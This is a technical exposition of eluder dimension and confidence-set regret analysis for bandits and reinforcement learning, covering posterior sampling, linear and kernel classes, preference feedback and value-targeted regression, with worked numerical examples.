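The left inequality holds because every star sequence and every threshold sequence is also an eluder sequence. For the right inequality, let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be an eluder sequence with functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$. The definition fixes the value of $f_j$ at $x_j$ and at the earlier points but leaves it free at the later ones. We draw a dot for each index and join dots $j<i$ with a red line if $f_j$ agrees with $f^*$ at $x_i$, and a blue line if it does not. Dots joined only by red lines form a star sequence, and dots joined only by blue lines form a threshold sequence. By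 Ramsey's theorem, any $4^k$ dots include $k$ that are all joined by lines of one colour. For example, any six dots contain a triangle of one colour, so every eluder sequence of length 6 contains a star or a threshold sequence of length 3.

| Class | VC dimension | Star number | Threshold dimension | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero function and indicators of $n$ points | 1 | $n$ | 2 | $n$ |
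| Thresholds on $n$ points | 1 | 2 | $n$ | $n$ |
| Parities over $D$ bits | $D$ | $D$ | $D$ | $D$ |
| Half-planes | 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

In every row the eluder dimension equals the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension, but for some classes it is exponentially larger than both. Li and colleagues construct such a class at random from $N$ points and $N$ functions besides $f^*$. Each $f_i$ agrees with $f^*$ before point $i$ and disagrees at point $i$, and a coin toss decides whether it agrees at each later point. The eluder dimension is $N$ for every outcome of the tosses. For $k$ given points and functions to form a star or threshold sequence, about $k^2/2$ tosses must have specific outcomes. There are about $N^{2k}$ ways to choose the points and functions, so once $k$ is a little more than $4\log_2N$, the expected number of such sequences is below 1. Some outcome of the tosses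 therefore gives a class whose star number and threshold dimension are of order $\log N$.

The theorem does not carry over directly to real-valued functions. Li and colleagues describe a class in which $f_i$ is 0 before point $i$, ε at point $i$ and 0.99ε afterwards. (The value at point $i$ should be slightly above ε, since the definition requires a difference greater than ε.) The eluder dimension with $f^* = 0$ equals the number of points. But the star number is 2, because two later differences of 0.99ε together exceed the allowed distance, and the threshold dimension is 1, because 0.99ε is too small to count as a disagreement.

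Blondal and colleagues give an equivalent description of the eluder dimension for finite binary classes. Each group of functions in the class has a list of the points on which its functions all agree, together with the common values. The eluder dimension is one less than the number of lists in the longest chain of groups in which each list extends the one before it. For the indicators with the zero function, the chain starts with the whole class, whose functions do not all agree at any point. Dropping one indicator at a time adds one point to the list until only the zero function is left, which gives $n+1$ lists.

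Finding the longest eluder sequence is computationally hard in general. Manurangsi (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of (Extended) Threshold Dimension and (Semi-)Ladder Index*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether the threshold dimension of a class, given as a table of values, or the semi-ladder index of a graph reaches a target. If one side of the graph lists functions and the other lists points, the semi-ladder index is the length of the longest eluder sequence with the constant function 1 as $f^*$. Under a standard strengthening of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either quantity well. However, an optimistic learner does not need to know the eluder dimension, because the squared radius β does not depend on it.

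### Kernel classes and other nonlinear functions

The determinant proof also works for some classes with infinitely many features. A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that gives the inner product of the feature vectors of two points, so the learner never has to write the features down. For points $x_1,\dots,x_m$, let $K$ be the $m\times m$ matrix of these inner products. The ratio $\det V_{m+1}/\lambda^d$ from the linear proof equals $\det(I+K/\lambda)$, which makes sense even when $d$ is infinite. If the $m$ points form an independent sequence, this determinant is at least $(3/2)^m$, so

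$$m \le \frac{\log\det(I+K/\lambda)}{\log(3/2)} \approx 4.9\cdot\tfrac12\log\det(I+K/\lambda) .$$

Half the log-determinant is the information gain, which is the information that $m$ observations at these points, with noise variance λ, give about a random function drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $k$. If the largest information gain grows more slowly than $m$, the inequality fails for large $m$ and the eluder dimension is finite. Li and colleagues report a 2021 result by Huang and others that the information gain and the eluder dimension are equivalent for kernel classes, so the information gain also bounds the eluder dimension from below.

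Beyond kernels, the known small bounds mostly concern functions that are close to linear. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* lists linear, quadratic and generalised linear classes, and requires a slope bounded away from zero for the last. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) bounds a related quantity, the "task-eluder dimension", for functions $g(w^\top B^\top x)$, in which a matrix $B$ first reduces a $d$-dimensional input to $k$ dimensions and $g$ may be nonlinear. The bound is of order $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and does not depend on $d$. It assumes that the extra loss from using the wrong parameters is proportional, up to constants, to a power of the distance between the vectors $Bw$. A ReLU unit with a bias can violate such a condition, because two distant settings of its parameters may both give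 zero on almost every input.

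## From shrinking confidence sets to a regret bound

While the true function stays in the confidence set, an optimistic learner loses at most the width $w_t(a_t)$ in round $t$. Its total regret is therefore at most the sum of the widths at the actions it chose. Russo and Van Roy bound this sum by first counting the rounds in which the width is large. For every ε > 0 and every sequence of actions, the number of rounds $t \le T$ with $w_t(a_t) > \varepsilon$ is at most

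$$\left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\right)d, \qquad d = \dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon).$$

In this section, $d$ is the eluder dimension, not the number of features. The confidence set is the ball around the least-squares fit. If β grows with time, the formula uses its final value.

### A wide action depends on few groups of earlier actions

If the width at $a_t$ exceeds ε, the confidence set contains two functions $f$ and $g$ that differ by more than ε at $a_t$. In empirical distance over the earlier actions, both are within $\sqrt\beta$ of the fit, so they are within $2\sqrt\beta$ of each other.

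We cannot always apply the definition of the eluder dimension to the whole past at once, because $f$ and $g$ can be too far apart there. If $2\sqrt\beta$ were at most ε, $a_t$ would be ε-independent of all earlier actions, which could happen at most $d$ times, and the proof would end here. But β is usually much larger than ε². For 1,024 functions with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, $2\sqrt\beta$ is about 8.9, while two functions with values between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1 at a point.

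The definition still applies to parts of the past. Take a group of earlier actions on which $a_t$ is ε-dependent. Any two functions whose empirical distance on that group is at most ε also differ by at most ε at $a_t$. Since $f$ and $g$ differ by more than that at $a_t$, their squared distance on the group must exceed ε². If $a_t$ is ε-dependent on $K$ groups that share no rounds, the squared distance between $f$ and $g$ over the whole past exceeds $K\varepsilon^2$. It is also at most $4\beta$, so

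$$K < \frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

With β ≈ 19.9 and ε = 0.5, a wide action can depend on at most 317 separate groups.

### Sorting the wide actions into groups

We go through the wide rounds in order and sort their actions into groups. Each action goes into the first group on which it is not ε-dependent. If it is ε-dependent on every existing group, it starts a new one.

Every member of a group is ε-independent of the members that came before it, so no group has more than $d$ members. After τ wide rounds there are therefore at least τ/d groups, and the action that started the last group depended on all the others. Any sequence of τ wide actions thus contains one that depends on at least τ/d − 1 disjoint groups of its predecessors. This number must be below $4\beta/\varepsilon^2$, which gives

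$$\tau < \left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\right)d .$$

Russo and Van Roy fix the number of groups in advance and reach the same count.

The parities over two bits make a small example. The actions are the strings 01, 10 and 11, and a parity pays 1 if the string has an even number of ones in the positions it checks and 0 otherwise. At scales below 1, a string depends on a group exactly when it is a sum, modulo 2, of strings in the group. The eluder dimension is 2. Suppose that the wide rounds bring seven actions in this order:

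| Wide round | Action | Groups it depends on | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | none | starts group 1 |
| 2 | 01 | 1 | starts group 2 |
| 3 | 10 | none | group 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | group 2 |
| 5 | 01 | 1 and 2 | starts group 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 and 2 | group 3 |
| 7 | 11 | 1, 2 and 3 | starts group 4 |

In round 6, the string 10 depends on group 2 because 01 + 11 = 10, even though the learner has not played 10 in that group. By round 7, three groups are full. If the set is still wide at the seventh action, two of its functions differ at 11, so they also differ at least once in each of the three groups. Their squared distance is therefore at least 3, which is possible only if $4\beta \ge 3$.

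For linear functions, Yingru Li's *Eluder Dimension and Potential Lemma* (2021) uses actions whose feature vectors are the coordinate directions, played in turn. Each full cycle forms one group, and after $K$ cycles the next action depends on each of the $K$ groups.

### Adding up the widths

The count does not restrict when the wide rounds occur. In a contextual bandit, for example, a new kind of context may first appear after thousands of rounds and make a wide action available. The proof therefore orders the widths by size instead of by time. Let $w_{(1)} \ge w_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge w_{(T)}$ be the sorted widths and let $C$ be the largest possible width. From here on, $d$ is taken at the scale $1/T$.

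Widths of at most $1/T$ add up to at most 1. Suppose that the $k$-th largest width is above $1/T$, and pick any ε between $1/T$ and $w_{(k)}$. At least $k$ rounds have a width above ε, so the lemma gives

$$k \le \left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\right)d, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \varepsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{4\beta d}{k-d}} \quad\text{for } k>d .$$

This step uses the fact that the eluder dimension does not increase with the scale, so its value at $1/T$ covers every larger ε. Letting ε approach $w_{(k)}$ gives the same bound for $w_{(k)}$ itself. For the first $d$ widths the proof uses the trivial bound $C$. Since $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt T$ is at most $2\sqrt T$,

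$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t(a_t) \le 1 + dC + \sum_{k=d+1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{4\beta d}{k-d}} \le 1 + dC + 4\sqrt{d\beta T} .$$

The scale $1/T$ is convenient but finer than necessary. Foster and Rakhlin leave the scale ε free, which replaces the 1 by $\varepsilon T$, and then choose the best value. At $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt T$ the small widths add at most $\sqrt T$, which is no larger in order than the main term. The choice matters when the eluder dimension grows quickly at small scales. If it grows like $\varepsilon^{-q}$ and β is fixed, the two terms balance at ε of order $T^{-1/(q+2)}$, and the bound on the sum of widths is of order $T^{(q+1)/(q+2)}$. For $q=1$ this is $T^{2/3}$, whereas the scale $1/T$ would give a useless bound of order $T$.

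### The regret of an optimistic learner

The bound on the sum of widths holds for every sequence of actions, and chance enters only through the question of whether the true function is in the set. For a finite class, it is there in all rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$ when $\beta = 8\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$. With that probability, optimism satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le 1 + dC + 8\sigma\sqrt{2\,d\,T\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}} .$$

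The number of actions does not appear in the bound. The logarithm measures how much data the learner needs to tell the candidate functions apart at the points it visits, and $d$ measures how far that knowledge carries over to other points. For an infinite class, the covering-number radius replaces β and the probability becomes $1-2\delta$.

Foster and Rakhlin's proof compares each function in the set with $f^*$, rather than comparing two functions in the set. The same sorting argument works with the version of the eluder dimension that fixes one function as the truth. With the loss-level set, 2β replaces 4β in the count, so the leading term falls from $4\sqrt{d\beta T}$ to about $2.8\sqrt{d\beta T}$.

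The lemma holds for any sequence, so its "actions" can also be pairs of a context and an action, and the contexts need not come from a fixed distribution. Russo and Van Roy even allow an adversary who sees the whole history and moves before the learner, with the adversary's move included in the pair. However, $d$ must then be defined over all such pairs, which makes it much larger for some classes.

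### The regret of posterior sampling

A posterior sampler does not maximise an upper bound, so the three-line argument for optimism does not apply to it. Russo and Van Roy instead use the fact that, given the past, the learner's action $a_t$ and the best action $a^*$ have the same distribution. Any function $U_t$ computed from past data therefore has the same expected value at both, so adding one value and subtracting the other changes nothing on average:

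$$\mathbb E\left[f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_t)\right] = \mathbb E\left[U_t(a_t) - f^*(a_t)\right] + \mathbb E\left[f^*(a^*) - U_t(a^*)\right].$$

Now let $U_t$ be the upper end of a confidence set. When the set contains $f^*$, the first difference on the right is at most the width at $a_t$ and the second is at most 0. When it does not, each of them can add at most $C$ to these values. Choosing $\delta = 1/(2T)$ keeps the total cost of such failures over $T$ rounds to at most $C$. For a finite class, this gives a bound on the Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret averaged over the prior:

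$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \le 1 + (d+1)\,C + 8\sigma\sqrt{2\,d\,T\log(2|\mathcal F|T)} .$$

The expected regret of optimism with the same δ obeys the same inequality for each true function separately. In *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, Russo and Van Roy present a single regret bound for both kinds of algorithm.

The posterior sampler chooses the same actions whichever confidence set the proof uses, so the smallest bound from any valid set applies to its regret.

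Consider $K$ actions whose mean rewards are unrelated and lie between 0 and 1. Both the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the covering number are then proportional to $K$, so the general bound is of order $K\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. A separate interval for each action is a better confidence set here. With those intervals, and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that posterior sampling has a Bayesian regret of at most

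$$2\min\{K,T\} + 4\sqrt{KT\,(2+6\log T)}$$

for every prior, including priors under which the actions are related. An optimistic learner that uses the least-squares ball would have to switch to the intervals to get this guarantee, while the posterior sampler gets it without any change. The same holds for linear models in which only $s$ of the $p$ coefficients are nonzero. A confidence set designed for sparse vectors gives posterior sampling a bound of order $\sqrt{spT}$ up to logarithms, compared with $p\sqrt T$ for the ordinary ellipsoid.

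In Russo and Van Roy's simulation, posterior sampling had lower regret than the optimistic algorithms with proved radii. They think the main reason is probably that good confidence sets are hard to design. Optimism with a tuned radius had even lower regret, so posterior sampling had an advantage only over optimism with proved radii.

The guarantee for posterior sampling bounds regret averaged over the prior, and it depends on the prior being right. By Markov's inequality, the probability of drawing a true function whose regret exceeds ten times the Bayesian regret is at most 10%. Russo and Van Roy show that if the learner samples with the wrong prior, its Bayesian regret under the right prior is at most its Bayesian regret under the wrong one times the largest ratio of the right density to the wrong density. This factor is at most 2 when the learner's prior gives every function at least half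 its correct weight. It is 1,024 when the true function is fixed and the learner's prior is uniform over 1,024 candidates, which makes the bound useless.

In some problems, symmetry makes the average regret equal to the worst-case regret. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, the actions' features fill a ball and the prior on the parameter vector is uniform over a sphere. The problem is the same in every direction, so posterior sampling has the same regret for each parameter vector.

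### Parities over ten bits

Let the actions be strings of ten bits, and let the class contain all 1,024 parities, each with mean rewards of 0 or 1. Observations have Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. We exclude the string of ten zeros because every parity equals 1 there, so the learner could play it forever without regret. This leaves 1,023 actions. With δ = 0.05, β is again about 19.9, and the eluder dimension is at most 10.

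All functions take the values 0 and 1, so the width at any action is either 0 or 1. A positive width exceeds every ε below 1, and letting ε approach 1 in the lemma gives at most

$$(4\times 19.85 + 1)\times 10 \approx 804$$

rounds with positive width. The optimistic learner loses reward only in such rounds, and at most 1 each time. With probability at least 95%, its regret is at most 804 however long it runs.

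If we treated the 1,023 actions as unrelated, $d$ would be 1,023 and the same formula would give about 82,000. Only playing an action would then reduce its width. Each play of an action on which two functions disagree adds 1 to their squared distance, which can be at most 79.4, so the action can stay wide for up to 80 plays. With parities, the plays of ten independent strings determine the values of all the others.

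For this problem, counting rounds gives a tighter bound than summing widths. Over 10,000 rounds, the general formula $1 + dC + 4\sqrt{d\beta T}$ gives about 5,650, because it allows for many small widths that a class with only two values cannot have. Comparing with the true function and using the loss-level set lowers the bound on the count further, to about 407 rounds.

A similar improvement is available whenever each action is either best or worse than the best by at least some gap Δ. A round with positive regret then has a width of at least Δ, and only about $(4\beta/\Delta^2+1)d$ rounds can be that wide. Summing just those widths gives

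$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le dC + \frac{8\beta d}{\Delta},$$

with $d$ measured at a scale just below Δ. For a fixed δ, this does not grow with $T$.

For posterior sampling with a uniform prior over the parities and $T = 10{,}000$, the proof needs δ = 1/20,000, which raises β to about 33.7 and bounds the Bayesian regret by about 1,360. Again by symmetry, this bound extends to each individual parity. For any two parities that check at least one position, some relabelling of the strings turns one into the other and maps the whole class onto itself. If the learner breaks ties at random, its regret is therefore the same for all 1,023 of these parities, and its regret is 0 for the parity that is 1 everywhere.

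These limits are still far above what the problem requires. About half of the actions have reward 1, so a learner that tested random strings a few times each would soon find an optimal one.

### Linear models

With $p$ features, the eluder dimension at scale $1/T$ and the squared radius are both of order $p\log T$. The regret bound for optimism and for posterior sampling is therefore of order

$$p\,\sqrt T\,\log T .$$

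Russo and Van Roy note that this bound is within a factor $\log T$ of a lower bound that Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis proved in 2010 for rich sets of actions, such as a ball of feature vectors. With only $K$ actions, the interval bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ is smaller when $K$ is much less than $p^2$. For generalised linear models, the eluder dimension grows by a factor $r^2$, where $r$ is the ratio of the steepest slope to the flattest, so the regret bound grows by a factor $r$.

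The order of growth is right, but the constants are large. Take ten features, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, and parameter and feature vectors of length at most 1. Mean rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed $2T$. After a million rounds, the eluder dimension $d$ is at most about 825 by the determinant inequality, and the best covering-number radius $\beta$ is about 334. This makes $4\sqrt{d\beta T}$ about 2.1 million, which is still above $2T$. The general theorem's bound falls below $2T$ only after about 1.1 million rounds.

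The linear ellipsoid reaches that point much sooner. Its width at an action is $2\rho_t\sqrt{x_t}$, where $x_t = \phi(a_t)^\top V_t^{-1}\phi(a_t)$. Each round multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by $1+x_t$, and $x_t \le 2\log(1+x_t)$ because $x_t$ is at most 1 when λ = 1. The sum of the $x_t$ is therefore at most twice the logarithm of the final determinant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t(a_t) \le 2\rho_T\sqrt{2\,T\log\det V_{T+1}} .$$

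With the radius of Kirschner and colleagues, this bound falls below $2T$ after about 1,500 rounds. Both proofs use the growth of the same determinant. The general proof first converts that growth into a count of independent points and then adds a radius from a cover, losing a constant factor at each step.

### Preferences instead of numerical rewards

The argument also works when the learner never sees a reward and only learns which of two actions a person prefers. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, study this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of their answers. A point is now a context $x$ with two actions $a$ and $a'$, and $f(x,a,a')$ is the probability that a person prefers $a$. The observation is 1 or 0, so least squares and the ball around the fit need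 no change. The aim is to find a good action for every context after $T$ comparisons, regardless of the reward lost along the way. The learner discards an action once the confidence set implies that it loses to another. It then asks about the context and pair of remaining actions with the largest width. Assume that each context has an action that at least ties with every other. With high probability this action is never discarded, and any action that survives to the end loses to it by a margin that is at most twice the width at that pair in every round. That width never exceeds the width at the queried pair, so the final margin is at most twice the average of the queried widths. By the bound on their sum, this is of order $\sqrt{d\log N/T}$ up to logarithms, where $N$ is the covering number. For the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the preference probability is a logistic function of a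 difference in linear rewards, this general bound is looser than Das and colleagues' specialised one by a factor $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope.

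## Regression on transitions and on value targets in Markov decision processes

In a bandit, a learner that overrates an action loses reward only in that round. In a Markov decision process, a wrong belief about where an action leads also distorts the estimated value of every earlier state. The learner can also collect data only in states it manages to reach. Confidence sets still work because the regret of an episode splits into one-step errors at the states and actions the learner visits. To control those errors, some algorithms fit the next state and others fit only its estimated value.

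### One-step errors along an episode

There are again $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, so $TH$ steps in total, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Write $PV(s,a)$ for the average of $V$ at the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose that in episode $t$ the learner picks a model with mean rewards $r_t$ and transitions $P_t$, and follows the policy $\pi_t$ that is optimal in this model. Let $V^t_h$ be the value of that policy in the model, and $V^{\pi_t}_h$ its value in the real process, with mean rewards $r$ and transitions $P$. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives, for the action $a$ that $\pi_t$ takes in state $s$,

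$$V^t_h(s) - V^{\pi_t}_h(s) = (r_t - r)(s,a) + (P_t-P)V^t_{h+1}(s,a) + P\left(V^t_{h+1}-V^{\pi_t}_{h+1}\right)(s,a).$$

The last term is the same gap one step later, averaged over the real next state. Repeating the step until the episode ends leaves

$$V^t_1(s_1) - V^{\pi_t}_1(s_1) = \mathbb E^{\pi_t}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} (r_t-r)(s_h,a_h) + (P_t-P)V^t_{h+1}(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The expectation is over the real process, so only errors at points where the learner also gets data matter. If the model is optimistic, the left side is at least the episode's regret. If the learner drew the model from its posterior, the left side equals the regret on average, for the same reason as in a bandit.

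Learning $r$ is ordinary regression. The new difficulty is the transition error $(P_t-P)V^t_{h+1}$.

### Regressing the next state

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) treats the state as a vector and writes the next state as a mean $\bar p(s,a)$ plus sub-Gaussian noise. A finite set of states fits this form if each state is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, since the mean is then the list of transition probabilities. The paper keeps one confidence set for the reward function and another for $\bar p$. Each is a ball around a least-squares fit, with the same covering-number radius as in a bandit. For the transitions, the empirical distance and the eluder dimension use the Euclidean length of the difference between two predicted vectors instead of the difference between two numbers.

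Their algorithm, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, goes back to a heuristic that Strens proposed in 2000. At the start of each episode, the learner samples a Markov decision process from its posterior, computes the optimal policy for that process, and follows it until the episode ends. The confidence sets appear only in the proof, as they do for posterior sampling in bandits.

The set for $\bar p$ limits errors in the predicted state, but regret depends on errors in value. To relate the two, Osband and Van Roy assume that if the means of two next-state distributions are a distance $x$ apart, the expected future values differ by at most $Kx$, where $K$ is a Lipschitz constant. This is weaker than requiring the value function itself to be smooth, because averaging over the noise smooths the expected value. For example, if the state is a position on a line, the noise is Gaussian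 with standard deviation σ, and the value jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, then the expected value changes with the mean at a rate of at most $0.4/\sigma$, so $K = 40$ when σ = 0.01.

The assumption also implies that two next-state distributions with the same mean have the same future value. That holds if the noise has the same distribution everywhere, but it can fail if some actions make the next state more variable than others.

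For the regret averaged over the prior, Osband and Van Roy prove a bound of order

$$\sigma_R\sqrt{d_K(\mathcal R)\,d_E(\mathcal R)\,TH} + \mathbb E[K]\,\sigma_P\sqrt{d_K(\mathcal P)\,d_E(\mathcal P)\,TH}$$

up to logarithms. Here $\mathcal R$ and $\mathcal P$ are the classes of reward and transition functions, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_P$ are the noise levels, $d_K$ is the Kolmogorov dimension and $d_E$ is the eluder dimension at scale $1/(TH)$. Each half has the form of the bandit bound. In the example with the jump, $K\sigma_P$ is 0.4 for every noise level, so this leading term does not grow as the noise shrinks. The lower-order terms, which also contain $K$, do grow.

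$K$ can be very large when the states are unrelated. For $S$ states with values between 0 and $H$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $K \le \frac H2\sqrt S$, with equality when the value function is $H$ on half of the states and 0 on the rest. The bound is 5,000 for a million states and $H = 10$.

### The cost of updating once per episode

The learner changes its policy only between episodes, so the confidence set at step $h$ does not yet reflect the $h-1$ observations from the current episode. This weakens the lemma that counts wide rounds. Up to $H-1$ of the groups in its proof may contain a point from the current episode, and the confidence set does not yet limit how far its functions differ there. The proof has to discard those groups, and the count becomes

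$$\left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+H\right)d_E ,$$

with $H$ in place of the 1 in the bandit version. In the sum of widths, the term $d_E\,C$ becomes $H d_E\,C$, where $C$ is the largest possible width. Some cost of this kind is real. A learner that overrates an untried action can take it at all $H$ steps of an episode before it corrects the mistake, and it may do so again for each action it has not yet tried. But the extra term does not grow with the number of episodes, apart from logarithms.

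### Linear-quadratic control

In a linear-quadratic system the next state is a linear function of the state and the action plus noise, and the reward is minus a quadratic cost. The optimal value then has the form $-s^\top Q s$. Its slope is at most $2\lambda_1 C$ if $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $Q$ and the state never has length above $C$. For an $n$-dimensional system Osband and Van Roy obtain a Bayesian regret of order

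$$\sigma\, C\,\lambda_1\, n^2\sqrt{TH}$$

up to logarithms. Earlier bounds for this problem had constants exponential in the dimension, or required the system to be sparse.

Part of the $n^2$ comes from a loose step. For linear functions with $p$ features and $n$ outputs, they bound the eluder dimension by a multiple of $np$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each output separately gives

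$$\sum_{i=1}^n\langle\theta_i,\phi\rangle^2 \le \left(\sum_{i=1}^n\theta_i^\top V\theta_i\right)\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi ,$$

and the determinant proof for a single output then goes through unchanged. The eluder dimension is therefore of order $p$, however many outputs there are. When $p$ is proportional to $n$, this lowers the transition part of the bound from $n^2$ to $n^{3/2}$. An unknown quadratic reward still costs $n^2$, because it has about $p^2$ coefficients and an eluder dimension of the same order.

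### Fitting only the next state's value

A transition model can be wrong in ways that make no difference to the reward. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, judge a model only by how well it predicts the value of the next state. After each step of episode $i$ the learner stores the state, the action, the value function $V^i_{h+1}$ that it was using, and the number $V^i_{h+1}(s^i_{h+1})$ which that function assigns to the observed next state. The fitted model minimises

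$$\sum_{i<t}\sum_{h=1}^H\left(P'V^i_{h+1}(s^i_h,a^i_h) - V^i_{h+1}(s^i_{h+1})\right)^2$$

over all models $P'$ in the class. The confidence set is again a ball, which contains the models whose predicted values on the stored data are close to those of the fitted model. In each episode the learner chooses the model in the set with the highest optimal value and follows its optimal policy. Ayoub and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function.

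This is least-squares regression with triples $(s,a,V)$ as inputs. Each model $P'$ defines the function $f(s,a,V) = P'V(s,a)$, and the class of these functions has a covering number and an eluder dimension like any other. The learner fixes $V^i_{h+1}$ before episode $i$ begins, so the value of the next state equals the true model's prediction plus mean-zero noise. Values lie in an interval of length $H$, so $\sigma = H/2$ and the main term of the radius, $8\sigma^2\log(2N/\delta)$, is $2H^2\log(2N/\delta)$.

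The Lipschitz constant disappears because the transition error in the regret, $(P_t-P)V^t_{h+1}(s_h,a_h)$, is the difference between two functions in this class at the point $(s_h,a_h,V^t_{h+1})$. The width of the confidence set bounds it directly. With $d$ for the eluder dimension and $N$ for the covering number of the class, the leading term of the regret bound is

$$4\sqrt{d\,\beta\,TH}, \qquad\text{which is of order}\qquad H\sqrt{d\,\log N\cdot TH} .$$

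This bound holds with high probability for each true model.

The gain from value targets depends on the problem, because adding $V$ to the input enlarges the domain. With $S$ unrelated states and $A$ actions, the eluder dimension is at most $SA$ for next-state regression. It is of order $S^2A$ for value-targeted regression, because each state-action pair has $S$ unknown coefficients. The factor $\sqrt S$ in the Lipschitz constant offsets this difference, so both bounds are about $HS^2A\sqrt{TH}$. The best algorithms for unstructured problems have a much smaller dependence, $\sqrt{SA}$.

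Value targets help more when the transitions have few parameters. In a linear mixture model, $P = \sum_j\theta_jP_j$ with $p$ known models $P_j$ and unknown weights $\theta_j$. Then $PV(s,a)$ is linear in $\theta$ with the $p$ features $P_jV(s,a)$. Both $d$ and $\log N$ are therefore of order $p$ up to logarithms, and the regret is of order $p\sqrt{H^3T}$. Ayoub and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $H\sqrt{pT}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{pH}$. Zhou and others nearly closed this gap in 2021 with variance-weighted regression.

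Ayoub and colleagues tested how well a learner does when it fits its model to value estimates that are themselves wrong, especially early on. They used RiverSwim, a chain of three to five states in which the learner has to swim against a current to reach the large reward. With optimism, value targets gave lower regret than next-state frequencies, and 100,000 episodes were barely enough for the other algorithms to learn a good policy. When the learner explored by taking an occasional random action instead, value targets did worse than next-state frequencies. A value-targeted model is accurate only for the value functions the learner has used, so the learner needs another source of exploration. The problems were very small, and the experiments used confidence bounds specialised to linear models.

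The remaining obstacle is computational, because finding the most favourable model in the confidence set is intractable in general. Posterior sampling avoids this search, but it requires exact samples from the posterior and a way to solve the sampled MDP.

### Least-squares value iteration and the moving target

In a linear Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are $P(s'\mid s,a) = \langle\phi(s,a),\mu(s')\rangle$, where $\phi$ consists of $p$ known features and $\mu$ is unknown. A model class has $p$ unknown numbers for every state, so its covering number grows with the number of states. But $PV$ is linear in $\phi$ for every $V$, so $p$ numbers describe it. An algorithm that fits value functions directly can use this $p$-dimensional description.

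Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, do so for a general class $\mathcal F$ of functions of state and action. Before episode $t$ the learner works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it already has a value function $V^t_{h+1}$ for the next step, and it fits a function $f^t_h\in\mathcal F$ by least squares to the targets

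$$r + V^t_{h+1}(s')$$

over all past transitions. It then sets

$$Q^t_h(s,a) = \min\left\{f^t_h(s,a) + b^t_h(s,a),\ H\right\}, \qquad V^t_h(s) = \max_a Q^t_h(s,a),$$

where the bonus $b^t_h(s,a)$ is the width of the confidence set around $f^t_h$. During the episode the learner takes the action with the largest $Q^t_h$. There is no search for a favourable model or function, because the bonus makes the estimate optimistic separately at each state and action.

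To see why, suppose that the confidence set contains the true backup $r + PV^t_{h+1}$. The backup is then within $b^t_h$ of the fit, so

$$r + PV^t_{h+1} \le f^t_h + b^t_h \le r + PV^t_{h+1} + 2b^t_h .$$

If $V^t_{h+1}$ is at least the optimal value, the left inequality implies $Q^t_h \ge Q^*_h$, so this holds for all $h$ by induction from the last step. The right inequality bounds the one-step error by $2b^t_h$. Summing these errors along the episodes bounds the regret by twice the sum of the bonuses at the visited points, plus a term of order $H\sqrt{TH}$ for the randomness of the transitions.

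In value iteration, the hard part is to show that the confidence set contains the backup. Value-targeted regression keeps, for each transition, the value function in use when the learner observed it. Value iteration instead recomputes all the targets with the latest $V^t_{h+1}$, which the learner has fitted to the same transitions. The noise in a target, $V^t_{h+1}(s') - PV^t_{h+1}(s,a)$, therefore no longer has mean zero given the past.

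In an extreme case, every next state is new, as in a continuous space, and the learner may use any value function. Its value function could then equal $H$ at exactly the next states in its data and 0 everywhere else. Every target would be at least $H$ and the fit would predict about $H$, although the expected value of the next state is 0. The learner cannot avoid this by keeping the old targets, because $f^t_h$ has to approximate the backup of the current value function.

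The remedy is another union bound, this time over the value functions that the algorithm could produce. For one $V$ fixed in advance, the usual argument works and gives a squared radius of order $H^2\log(N(\mathcal F)/\delta)$. Wang and colleagues cover the possible functions $V^t_{h+1}$ by a finite set and apply the argument to each. Since the fit $f^t_{h+1}$ and the bonus $b^t_{h+1}$ determine $V^t_{h+1}$, the radius becomes

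$$\beta \approx H^2\left(\log N(\mathcal F) + \log|\mathcal W| + \log\frac{TH}{\delta}\right)$$

up to a constant, where $\mathcal W$ is the set of possible bonus functions.

So the bonus must come from a small set. In the linear case it has the form $\sqrt{\beta\,\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ for a $p\times p$ matrix $\Lambda$, and $\log|\mathcal W|$ is of order $p^2$. For a general class the bonus depends on all the visited points. In a large state space each point adds to $\log|\mathcal W|$, so $\beta$ would grow about as fast as the number of data points and the confidence set would stay wide.

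### Sensitivity sampling

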